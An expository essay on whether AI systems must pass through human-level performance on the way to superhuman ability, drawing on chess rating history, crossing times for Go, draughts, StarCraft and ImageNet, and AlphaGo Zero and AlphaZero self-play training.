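# Is human-level performance a necessary waypoint in AI capability development?

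## What "passing through human level" means

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by scoring it and people on the same task, such as playing chess or translating a letter. The human range on a task runs from the score of the weakest ordinary performer to that of the best. A system is superhuman on a task if it does better than the best people under stated conditions, such as the same time limit. "Human-level" is a looser term that can mean a score within the human range on one task or the ability to do everything a person can.

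Machines overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reports that by early 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects but still failed at some basic tasks. It is less clear whether a system that ends up better than people has to be about as good as people first. If it does, human level is a waypoint, meaning a level that a system reaches on the way to a higher one, whether or not it stays there.

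The answer affects how much time people would have to adjust. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, asked how long it would take to get from an AI of normal human ability to one of Einstein's ability. If it takes decades rather than a weekend, people will live for a long time alongside machines roughly as able as themselves.

### Three readings of the question

In the narrowest sense, a system passes through human level on a single task if its score falls within the human range at some point in its history. A chess program that once lost to club players, later drew with masters and now beats the world champion has done this. This sense ignores the program's other abilities, and Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* notes that narrow programs have become superhuman in many fields without having general intelligence.

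On the whole-profile reading, the question is whether there is a moment when all of a system's abilities together match a person's. This reading fits poorly with the way machines develop, as the research group AI Impacts explained in *Human-Level AI* (2014). If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many skills, because it qualifies only once its weakest skill has caught up. If the phrase means "worth as much as a person", a microscope may qualify, because a company will sometimes pay more for a microscope than for a worker. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system of about median human ability on most cognitive tasks, to be superhuman already on many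 tasks. Such a mixture is usually called an uneven profile, and the *International AI Safety Report* calls it "jagged".

On the slowdown reading, progress slows or stops once a system gets near human level. A slow crossing of the human range is not enough to show this, because the range may be wide. A program that gains 50 rating points every year, in a game where 2,200 points separate a beginner from the champion, needs 44 years to cross the range even though its progress never slows. Showing a slowdown requires comparing the rate of progress inside the range with the rates below and above it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems, because the advantages of digital machines, such as speed, memory and exact copying, grow with computing power. Diminishing returns to computing power might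 set a limit, but they see no reason for that limit to fall at human level.

The speed of passing through the human range is measured in either calendar time, the years a field takes to improve its systems, or training time, the hours, days or months one system takes to learn. Grace put the calendar time from beginner to superhuman play at about four decades for chess and about two for backgammon. The *International AI Safety Report* gives weeks or months for the first stage of training a large general-purpose model. The two measures can differ greatly, since a field may need decades to get its programs past the human range, while a later program may pass through the same range in one training run.

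### Chess ratings as a measure of the human range

Chess has the best-developed scale for comparing people with machines. The statistician Arpad Elo devised it, and an Elo rating is a number for playing strength in which the gap between two players gives their expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

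For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player can expect roughly 76 points from 100 games. Equal players can expect 50 each, and a player with a 400-point advantage can expect about 91.

The University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) count eleven 200-point units from an adult beginner, rated about 600, to the world champion. Chess programs are rated above 3,600, about four units higher than the best people. Under the Elo formula, a champion can expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a program rated 800 points higher.

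The formula uses only the gap between two players' ratings, so a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players who produced it, and that pool can change over time. By 2024 the ratings of weaker players no longer predicted their results well, so that March FIDE, the international chess federation, raised every rating between 1,000 and 2,000. A rating of 1,000 became 1,400, and one of 1,900 became 1,940. The bottom of the official human range rose by 400 points without any change in how well people played.

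A commenter under Grace's essay pointed out that the best chess players differ from beginners in practice as well as in talent, and perhaps mostly in practice. We therefore can't infer from the wide human range in chess how far apart people are in general intelligence, or how long an AI would take to cover that distance.

### The continuity argument

The case for human level as a necessary waypoint on a single task starts from the intermediate value theorem. A quantity that changes continuously from one value to another takes every value between them. If a system's score rises continuously from below that of the weakest ordinary human performer to above that of the best, it must at some time equal each person's score in that range.

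Real systems come in versions, so their scores move in steps. The argument still holds if no version improves on its predecessor by more than *b* − *a*, the full width of the human range. The version that follows the last one below *a* then scores within the human range, because scoring above *b* would require a gain of more than *b* − *a*. Smaller steps put more versions in the range. If the range is 2,200 Elo points wide and no step exceeds 100, at least 22 successive versions have ratings in it.

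Whether AI passes through human level then depends on whether the steps are small, which is an empirical question about technology. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument that they are. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. Christiano was writing about AGI and its effect on the economy, but the same reasoning applies to a score on one task. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument as the claim that whoever can build an impressive thing now could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier.

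*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, examines whether AI progress is likely to jump. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. Large jumps are very rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts found no argument convincing enough to expect one in AI, though it regards the question as open. This is good evidence for a presumption against jumps, but weaker evidence about any single task, because a rare jump on one of hundreds of tasks would not be surprising.

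The most obvious way for the argument to fail is a jump in capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a world in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with nothing in between. The jump has to be large compared with the human range. A 300-point gain could skip that range in a game where the best adult is only 100 points above the worst, but not in chess, where the range is much wider. Grace found that the clearest cases in which AI went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades were narrow or easy ones, namely arithmetic, some perceptual tasks and simple board games. Whether there is a jump also depends on what counts as a version of the system. A developer who tests only before and after training may see a jump where hourly tests would have shown gradual improvement.

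Other failures have to do with the people on the scale. If people answer yes-or-no questions about which they have no usable information, each of them will be right about half the time. The human range then shrinks to a single value, 50 per cent, which an untrained program can match by guessing. "Passing through" human level describes only the program's starting point. Other tasks, such as multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in a second, are beyond any human, so a machine that can do them has no human range to cross.

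Even for tasks people do perform, the range of human performance can change. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology and education make people more capable, so any comparison has to specify which people it includes and which tools they may use.

The last weak point is the assumption that performance can be measured on a single scale. AI Impacts imagines a machine that gives slightly worse haircuts than a hairdresser at a tiny fraction of the price, and asks whether that is human-level. The machine is worse than people on quality but far better on cost. It is similarly unclear whether a system is human-level if it can do everything a person can but costs ten billion dollars a year.

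When ability is measured on two scales instead of one, a machine can improve continuously from below human level to above it on both without ever matching a person on both at once. If its arithmetic improves first, it passes the person's level in arithmetic while it can barely hold a conversation, and by the time its conversation reaches the person's level, its arithmetic is far ahead. Each skill may rise smoothly through its own human range, but the machine matches a person as a whole only if it is within all of those ranges at the same moment, which would take a coincidence with a hundred skills.

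Averaging performance across tasks restores a single scale. The Legg-Hutter score, which two of the DeepMind report's authors proposed in 2007, averages performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues use it to informally ground the idea of a continuum of intelligence, and they grant that real systems may be jagged along it. A system whose average rises in small steps will pass the human average. But a machine with full marks on five tasks and none on the other five has the same average as a person with half marks on all ten, even though their abilities are very different. Continuity is therefore a good argument on the one-task reading but gives almost no support on the whole-profile reading. It has no bearing on the slowdown reading, because the theorem sets no minimum on the time that a quantity spends between *a* and *b*.

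### How strong a word "necessary" is

The claim that AI must pass through human level is false if it means that the alternative is contradictory. Being superhuman depends on present performance and requires no particular past. An engineer can copy a superhuman chess program to a new computer, and the copy will play at that level from its first move. Logic establishes the theorem but not its premise about small steps.

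A more modest claim is that whether a system must pass through human level depends on how it is trained. A system that learns by copying people may have to go through it, or may get stuck there, while a system trained another way might do neither. Researchers can test such claims by training two systems differently on the same task and comparing them.

Christiano's argument relies on a practical kind of necessity. Because many teams compete and build on earlier results, somebody will probably make a mediocre version of a technology before an excellent one. This can be true even if no law or training method requires it, but one well-hidden project or lucky idea could make it false.

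The online essay *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that nothing in theory prevents a student from exceeding the teacher. It treats whether current architectures, training processes and data are enough for an AI to do so as a separate question.

### What a system learns from

Training data fall into three broad kinds. Human-generated data are text, games, labels or demonstrations that people produced. Experimental data are measurements or recorded outcomes, such as where a storm made landfall, and their correctness does not depend on human judgement. Self-generated data come from the system's own acting, playing or problem-solving, and rules, a simulator or a checker supply the score.

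Some data are written down by people but determined by the physical world. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets. An AI that had to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out how planets move, which Brahe never did. Training an AI to predict human records can therefore reward knowledge that the people who wrote them lacked.

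How a system's output is scored matters as much as the data it trains on. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own raw output stops improving and may get worse. It can do better if it first improves that output, for example by searching through many attempts, and then trains on the improved version.

Developers of general-purpose models use these data in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. Sometimes the score comes from human raters and sometimes from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*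 that this difference matters greatly. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what the expert already appreciates, which they argue usually limits how good the system can become. If a person eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the system can learn from that outcome something that no expert expected.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the source of reward and the source of experience as separate matters. A model may get its scores from a machine and still practise only on problems that people chose.

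Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It supplies both scores and opponents that get stronger as the system does. In work on language models, "self-play" sometimes refers to methods designed only to reproduce a fixed set of examples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that these methods are a form of imitation and that the examples limit what they can achieve.

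That bound is one instance of the imitation ceiling, the claimed limit that would keep a system trained to copy people from exceeding them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early version, in which a perfect imitator does only as well as the people it copies, except that it may act faster and with fewer lapses. Silver and Sutton apply the claim to current AI and judge that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects.

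*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes the idea that a language model learns from a single teacher. The model imitates a vast number of writers and can draw on a breadth of knowledge that none of them had. What it means for such a model to pass through human level then depends largely on whether imitating many people makes it as capable as the average one, as capable as the best, or, by combining what they know, more capable than any of them.

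## Chess engines took about fifty years to cross the human range

Programmers wrote most of the rules by hand for the first chess programs to overtake people, and the programs gained strength mainly by calculating further ahead. Because they did not improve by copying people, no imitation ceiling applied to them. Their record against human players is unusually long and well measured, and it shows a slow, fairly even climb through the human range with no pause at the top.

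### Search and scoring

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that a chess engine looks ahead to positions that might arise and estimates how good each one is. The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. At the end of every branch, a scoring function turns the position into a number, for example by counting the pieces each side can capture or hem in. The engine then works backwards, assuming each player always picks the branch that is best for them, and plays the first move of the line that comes out best.

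The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. If each player had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean scoring a million. Real engines score fewer because they skip branches that cannot affect the result. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a sixfold increase in speed lets an engine search one level deeper. In the 1970s, one of the builders of the chess computer Belle ran matches between versions of it that differed only in speed. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

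An engine running on steadily faster computers gains search depth and rating points at a fairly steady rate. Nothing in this mechanism would make the gains stop at the human level.

### From beginner to champion

In 1951 Alan Turing published a chess program that he had to run by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

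Early programmers tried to reproduce the way people think about chess, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). In the late 1970s, Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might work better. The chess master David Levy had seen no point in a formal match against a computer before 1977, but then decided to play one. By 1980 the best programs were rated about 2,000. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½.

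That match did not prove that Deep Blue was the better player. Its score corresponds to an Elo advantage of only about 58 points, and if Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match by the same margin. In the early 2000s, a commentator quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess* thought that the top computers had caught up with the top grandmasters but saw no sign that they would pull away, because the best human players were improving just as fast. That forecast, which failed within a few years, is similar to the expectation that AI will level off near human ability.

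AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore ends the crossing in 2006 instead of 1997, the year of Kasparov's defeat. That year the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other, gave the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2,902. Kasparov's rating was 2,851, and the highest any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. For the start of the crossing, AI Impacts took 1957 and a rating of 800, the usual figure for a beginner. The evidence for this date is weak, because it comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose own sources AI Impacts could not find. The crossing took 49 years by these dates, longer than Grace's earlier figure of four decades mostly because that figure stopped at 1997.

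Programs gained 2,082 points in crossing the human range, from 800 to 2,882, or about 42 points a year. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3,558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or about 47 a year. The comparison is rough, because the later ratings come from programs playing each other and the earlier ones from games against people, but it shows no sign of a slowdown at human level. Programs also did not jump over the range. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of normal progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came after programs had crossed the range.

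### Crossing times for other tasks

AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks, always asking when machines passed a human beginner and when they passed the best people.

| Task | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, program rated about 800 | 2006, program rated 2,902 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, Arthur Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook's draws with the world champion | about 38 |
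| Go | 1987 or earlier, by informed guesses | 2017, AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, the game's release | 2018, AlphaStar's win over a professional | about 21 |
| Naming the objects in ImageNet photographs | 2012, 15.3% error | 2015, 4.5% error | 3 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below expert level | 2016, level with eye doctors | 10 or 20 |

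The dates for draughts and StarCraft rest on thin evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* bases its claim that Samuel's program played at beginner level in 1956 on the fact that IBM showed it to shareholders and the share price rose. The end date comes from a match in which Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. For StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, Korzekwa (2020) relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. AlphaStar's opponent in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the end date marks a high professional level but not clearly a superhuman one. The result also depended on how fast the program could give commands.

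Go has a better end date for crossing the human range, though the estimate in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) is indirect. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in a three-game match in May 2017. By October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace argued that if the May version would have won even 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one would have won more than half. This assumes that results carry over from one opponent to another, as they do in the Elo system.

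The ImageNet figure depends heavily on who counts as a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) based the lower mark on five volunteers, who sorted photographs with five guesses for each. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. The 2012 program beat the median volunteer but not the best one. The upper mark was the 5.1 per cent error rate of a single trained person, because nobody competes seriously at sorting photographs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines the range as about twice the human error rate to half of it, and finds that the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

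Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a figure of about ten years for this disease of the back of the eye, although the dates on the same page are 20 years apart. Neither figure is comparable with the figures for other tasks, because the first program was already close to expert level.

### How much came from faster computers

Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used for chess grew by 38 per cent a year, which makes about 23 doublings in 49 years. Grace estimates that a chess engine gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. At that rate, hardware would have supplied some 700 to 1,400 of the 2,082 points gained over the period, or between a third and two-thirds, and the rest would have to come from better software.

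The 30-to-60 figure, however, comes from engines of 2006 and later, and weaker programs gain more from speed. Belle gained 200 points from a sixfold speed-up, or about 77 per doubling. If that rate had held throughout, hardware would account for about 85 per cent of the crossing. But gains per level shrank above 2,000, so the true share is probably between 85 per cent and the share implied by the 30-to-60 figure. In a 2013 report, Grace judged the estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of all progress.

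Thompson and colleagues attribute a larger share of the progress to hardware. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with 242 more Elo points, and that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in performance among programs from 1957 to 2019. But software improved over the same years, so a line fitted to both trends attributes some of the programmers' contribution to hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineering experiments in which more computing power improved results, but these experiments show only that hardware helps, not that it caused 88 per cent of the variation.

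Running old software on new machines separates the effects of software and hardware more directly. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) took Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer, and gave it about 200 times as much computing power. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, a leading modern engine, it drew 18 and won none. hippke estimated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points out of a gap of 1,215, which leaves 77 per cent of the gap to software. In a similar test across only eight years, software and hardware contributed about equally.

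Tests of new software on old machines support the same conclusion. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of Stockfish running on a home computer from 1994 matches Deep Blue's rating. Most of the gains in these tests are above the human range, so the tests are only a loose guide to progress within it. The two kinds of test may also divide the gains between software and hardware differently. As Christiano points out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, some software is better only because its programmers designed it for bigger computers, so whether its advantage counts as software or hardware depends on the machine used for the comparison.

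### From games to general AI

In the 2015 essay, Grace used this kind of history to forecast general AI. If narrow programs usually take a long time to cross the human range, a general system will probably also need some time to go from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many skills should not speed this up much, because each skill would cross its own range gradually and at a different time. Grace also saw no clear reason for a general method to improve faster than a narrow one.

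One weakness, which Grace raised, is that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar problems and could all be exceptions. A reader's comment under Christiano's post adds a reason to expect this. Chess has a long record because progress was slow, whereas a problem solved by a single breakthrough leaves no fifty-year record to study. Games that researchers pursued for decades are therefore a sample biased towards slow crossings of the human range, and the quick crossing for ImageNet is consistent with that bias.

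The choice of starting point matters as much. AI Impacts gives 1,500 as the rating of an average player and 2,200 as professional level. An engine gaining 42 points a year would take about 33 years to get from the average player's rating to Carlsen's record, and about 16 years from professional level. Nobody knows which of these gaps is more like the gap between an ordinary worker and a scientist.

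The reader of Grace's essay pointed out that even the right distance would come partly from practice. The reader compared practice to special training in British history that a language model might receive after its general training, which might improve its answers as much as 20 years of progress in general models would. The reader suggested keeping the special training fixed, perhaps at zero, and measuring how quickly better general training carries a model across the human range. Separating practice from general ability matters less for predicting when machines will do a skilled job, because the people they compete with have had the practice.

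Grace also noted that hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while general AI may depend more on algorithms or data. If so, the time chess engines took to cross the human range partly reflects how fast computing budgets grew. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power for Go programs grew by 95 per cent a year, compared with 38 per cent for chess. If computing power for chess had grown as fast as it did for Go, with the same gain per doubling, the part of the crossing due to hardware would have taken about half as long. The histories are therefore better evidence for Grace's expectation of gradual progress through the human range than for any particular number of years.

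### The strongest engines against people now

Engines are still improving, but their ratings no longer show how far ahead of people they are. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another. Both ratings come from games between engines that start from shuffled positions, and neither is on the scale used for human players. Ordinary games against people would not measure the gap either, because people would lose every game, which shows only that the gap is large.

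Handicap games do better. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned largely by playing itself, has special versions that start without some of their pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025 one of them played 31 games without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, who had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent of the points. This gave it a performance rating of 2,321, the level of a strong master. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as judged by Stockfish. The organisers estimate that a grandmaster rated about 2,600 would have an even match against Leela if it started without a knight.

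People do much worse at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 to Leela when it played without a knight and 9½–4½ when it played without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried for the prize, and only Jeffery Xiong, with a blitz rating above 2,700, won it, by 20 points to 14.

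The date when machines overtook people also depends on the time limit. By the usual estimate, strong players perform about 500 points worse at blitz than in long games. Over 40 moves, the Jerusalem time limit allows about 25 times as much thinking time per move as a common blitz limit of three minutes plus two seconds a move. At Grace's rate, an engine given 25 times less computing would lose only about 140 to 280 points. By this rough estimate, people lose 220 to 360 points more than engines do, which is five to nine years of progress at the average pace. Engines therefore probably passed the best blitz players several years before they passed the best players in long games.

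## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go programs had stayed at about strong amateur level for years, as Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play*, and experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least a decade away. Progress resumed when the methods changed, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

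AlphaGo learned partly from games between people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only from games against itself. It began with random moves and within three days was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee. Its training run therefore shows what happens around human level when imitating people cannot limit a system's performance.

### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program with a single neural network. The network takes in the current position and the few positions before it, and outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, one for each possible move. It also outputs a number, *v*, between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, with +1 meaning a certain win.

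Training repeats four steps.

1. In each position the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into the scores of the moves that led there. This procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search.
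2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second list of probabilities, *π*. The program chooses its move from *π* and plays on against itself until the game ends. The rules then supply the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. The program adjusts the network so that *p* moves towards *π* and *v* moves towards *z*.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

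The adjustment in step 3 reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. The middle term sums over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The last term, where *θ* is the network's parameters and *c* is a small constant, discourages large parameters to keep the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

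If the search splits its simulations 80–20 between two moves the network had rated 50–50, the middle term is about 0.69. It falls to 0.50 if the network changes its ratings to 80–20. If the network valued the player's position at 0.4 and the player won, the first term is 0.6², or 0.36.

The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone, because it evaluates positions further ahead in the game. Training makes the network more likely to choose those moves, so the next search starts from a better network. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates an improved version of itself, which gets stronger as the network learns.

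Silver and colleagues still gave the program some human knowledge, though none about which moves are good. They supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They also took the network's design from research on image recognition.

### From random moves to beyond Lee Sedol

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and life-and-death (whether a surrounded group of stones can survive). Within 24 hours it was beating a program of the same design that had learned from human games. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0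 under the time limits of the Seoul match against Lee Sedol.

On this evidence, AlphaGo Zero did pass through the human range, in a day and a half, while Go programs as a whole had taken three decades or more. It did so in small steps. At 25,000 games per batch, its 4.9 million games make nearly 200 batches, and about 90 of these fall between hour 3 and hour 36 if the pace was steady. The evidence is weakest for the start of this range, because Silver and colleagues judged the 3-hour program beginner-like from how it played and do not report games against actual beginners.

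They then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games and rated it against the earlier programs.

| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
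| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, network only, with no search | Self-play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues tied this scale to people by including the matches against the European champion, Fan Hui, and against Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between related programs come out too high. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put him near 3,500, though five games give only a rough estimate. By that estimate, the final AlphaGo Zero was about 1,700 points above one of the best human players. Its network without search was only about 90 points below the program that beat Fan Hui.

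DeepMind soon applied the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

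Other developers have repeated the result in Go with very different amounts of computing. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), the open-source program ELF OpenGo became superhuman after two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips. KataGo, another open-source program, learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo by the measure in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). How long a program spends in the human range therefore depends on the developer's hardware and methods as well as on the game.

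### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict human moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They trained it for three days using the same loss, but with much less weight on the win estimate.

The human-trained network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first day. At the end of training, the human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 per cent right in a separate set of professional games, against 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who won those games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

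AlphaGo Zero thus evaluated positions better but matched professionals' moves less often. Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may differ in kind from human strategy. However, the difference did not keep growing. After 40 days of training, the larger network matched professional moves 51.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the network trained for three days.

This experiment is good evidence that copying people makes a program stronger at first but weaker in the end. The human-trained network stayed weaker because it was trained to copy human moves throughout. Using human games does not always keep a program near human strength, though. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then trained by self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and no professional won a game against it. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master, unlike AlphaGo Zero, also used hand-designed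 inputs and fast simulated games, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human games.

### Did progress slow at professional strength?

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the swings in strength or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. Its progress did slow, however. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to get from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level. The 40-day run finished 1,446 Elo points above that level, an average gain of roughly 40 points a day.

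AlphaZero's gains in chess shrank in a similar way as training went on. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) played versions from different stages of one training run against each other at about a second a move. Each training step adjusted the network on a batch of 4,096 positions. The version after 64,000 steps was about 350 Elo points stronger than the version after 32,000. The next doubling, to 128,000 steps, added only about 140 points. McGrath and colleagues did not rate these versions against people, so the figures don't show where the human range lies.

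AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks, whereas a barrier at professional strength would have left it near Lee Sedol's level. A bend in the learning curve near professional strength could be mistaken for a barrier, but any learning curve would bend if each doubling of training brought a smaller gain. The training method also gives no reason to expect a barrier, because the loss doesn't refer to people and the program always plays an opponent about as strong as itself.

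### AlphaZero's route compared with the human one

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players know, including standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries. It later dropped some of these in favour of previously unknown variations. It did not always learn in the same order as humans. Ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders too.

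McGrath and colleagues studied the order of learning in chess more systematically. They saved copies of AlphaZero's network during a run of a million steps and tested what each copy had encoded. They expressed human chess concepts, such as which side has more material (the total value of its pieces) or whether a player threatens checkmate, as formulas that give a number for any position. Some formulas came from Stockfish, and the team wrote 116 others. For each concept, layer and saved copy, they fitted a linear model to predict the concept's value from the layer's activity, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then tested the model on 30,000 other positions. If its predictions were accurate, the network had encoded the concept in a form that was easy to read off.

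Many concepts could be detected in the network from around 32,000 training steps. Material began to influence its win estimates at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and piece mobility followed from 32,000. Familiar openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the network adopted the most popular first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the run. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, suggests that this was a critical period of rapid learning.

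Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, examined random samples of 100 games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version had a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth and the 32,000-step version a solid one. Later versions differed mainly in how well they understood attacks on the king. Human pupils also start by learning piece values, so in this respect AlphaZero's path resembles an individual player's.

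AlphaZero's choice of first moves in chess narrowed during training, while human players' choices widened over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues compared the two using entropy, which measures in bits how evenly choices are distributed. The untrained network gave White's 20 possible first moves about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. In three training runs this fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. Human games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened with the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

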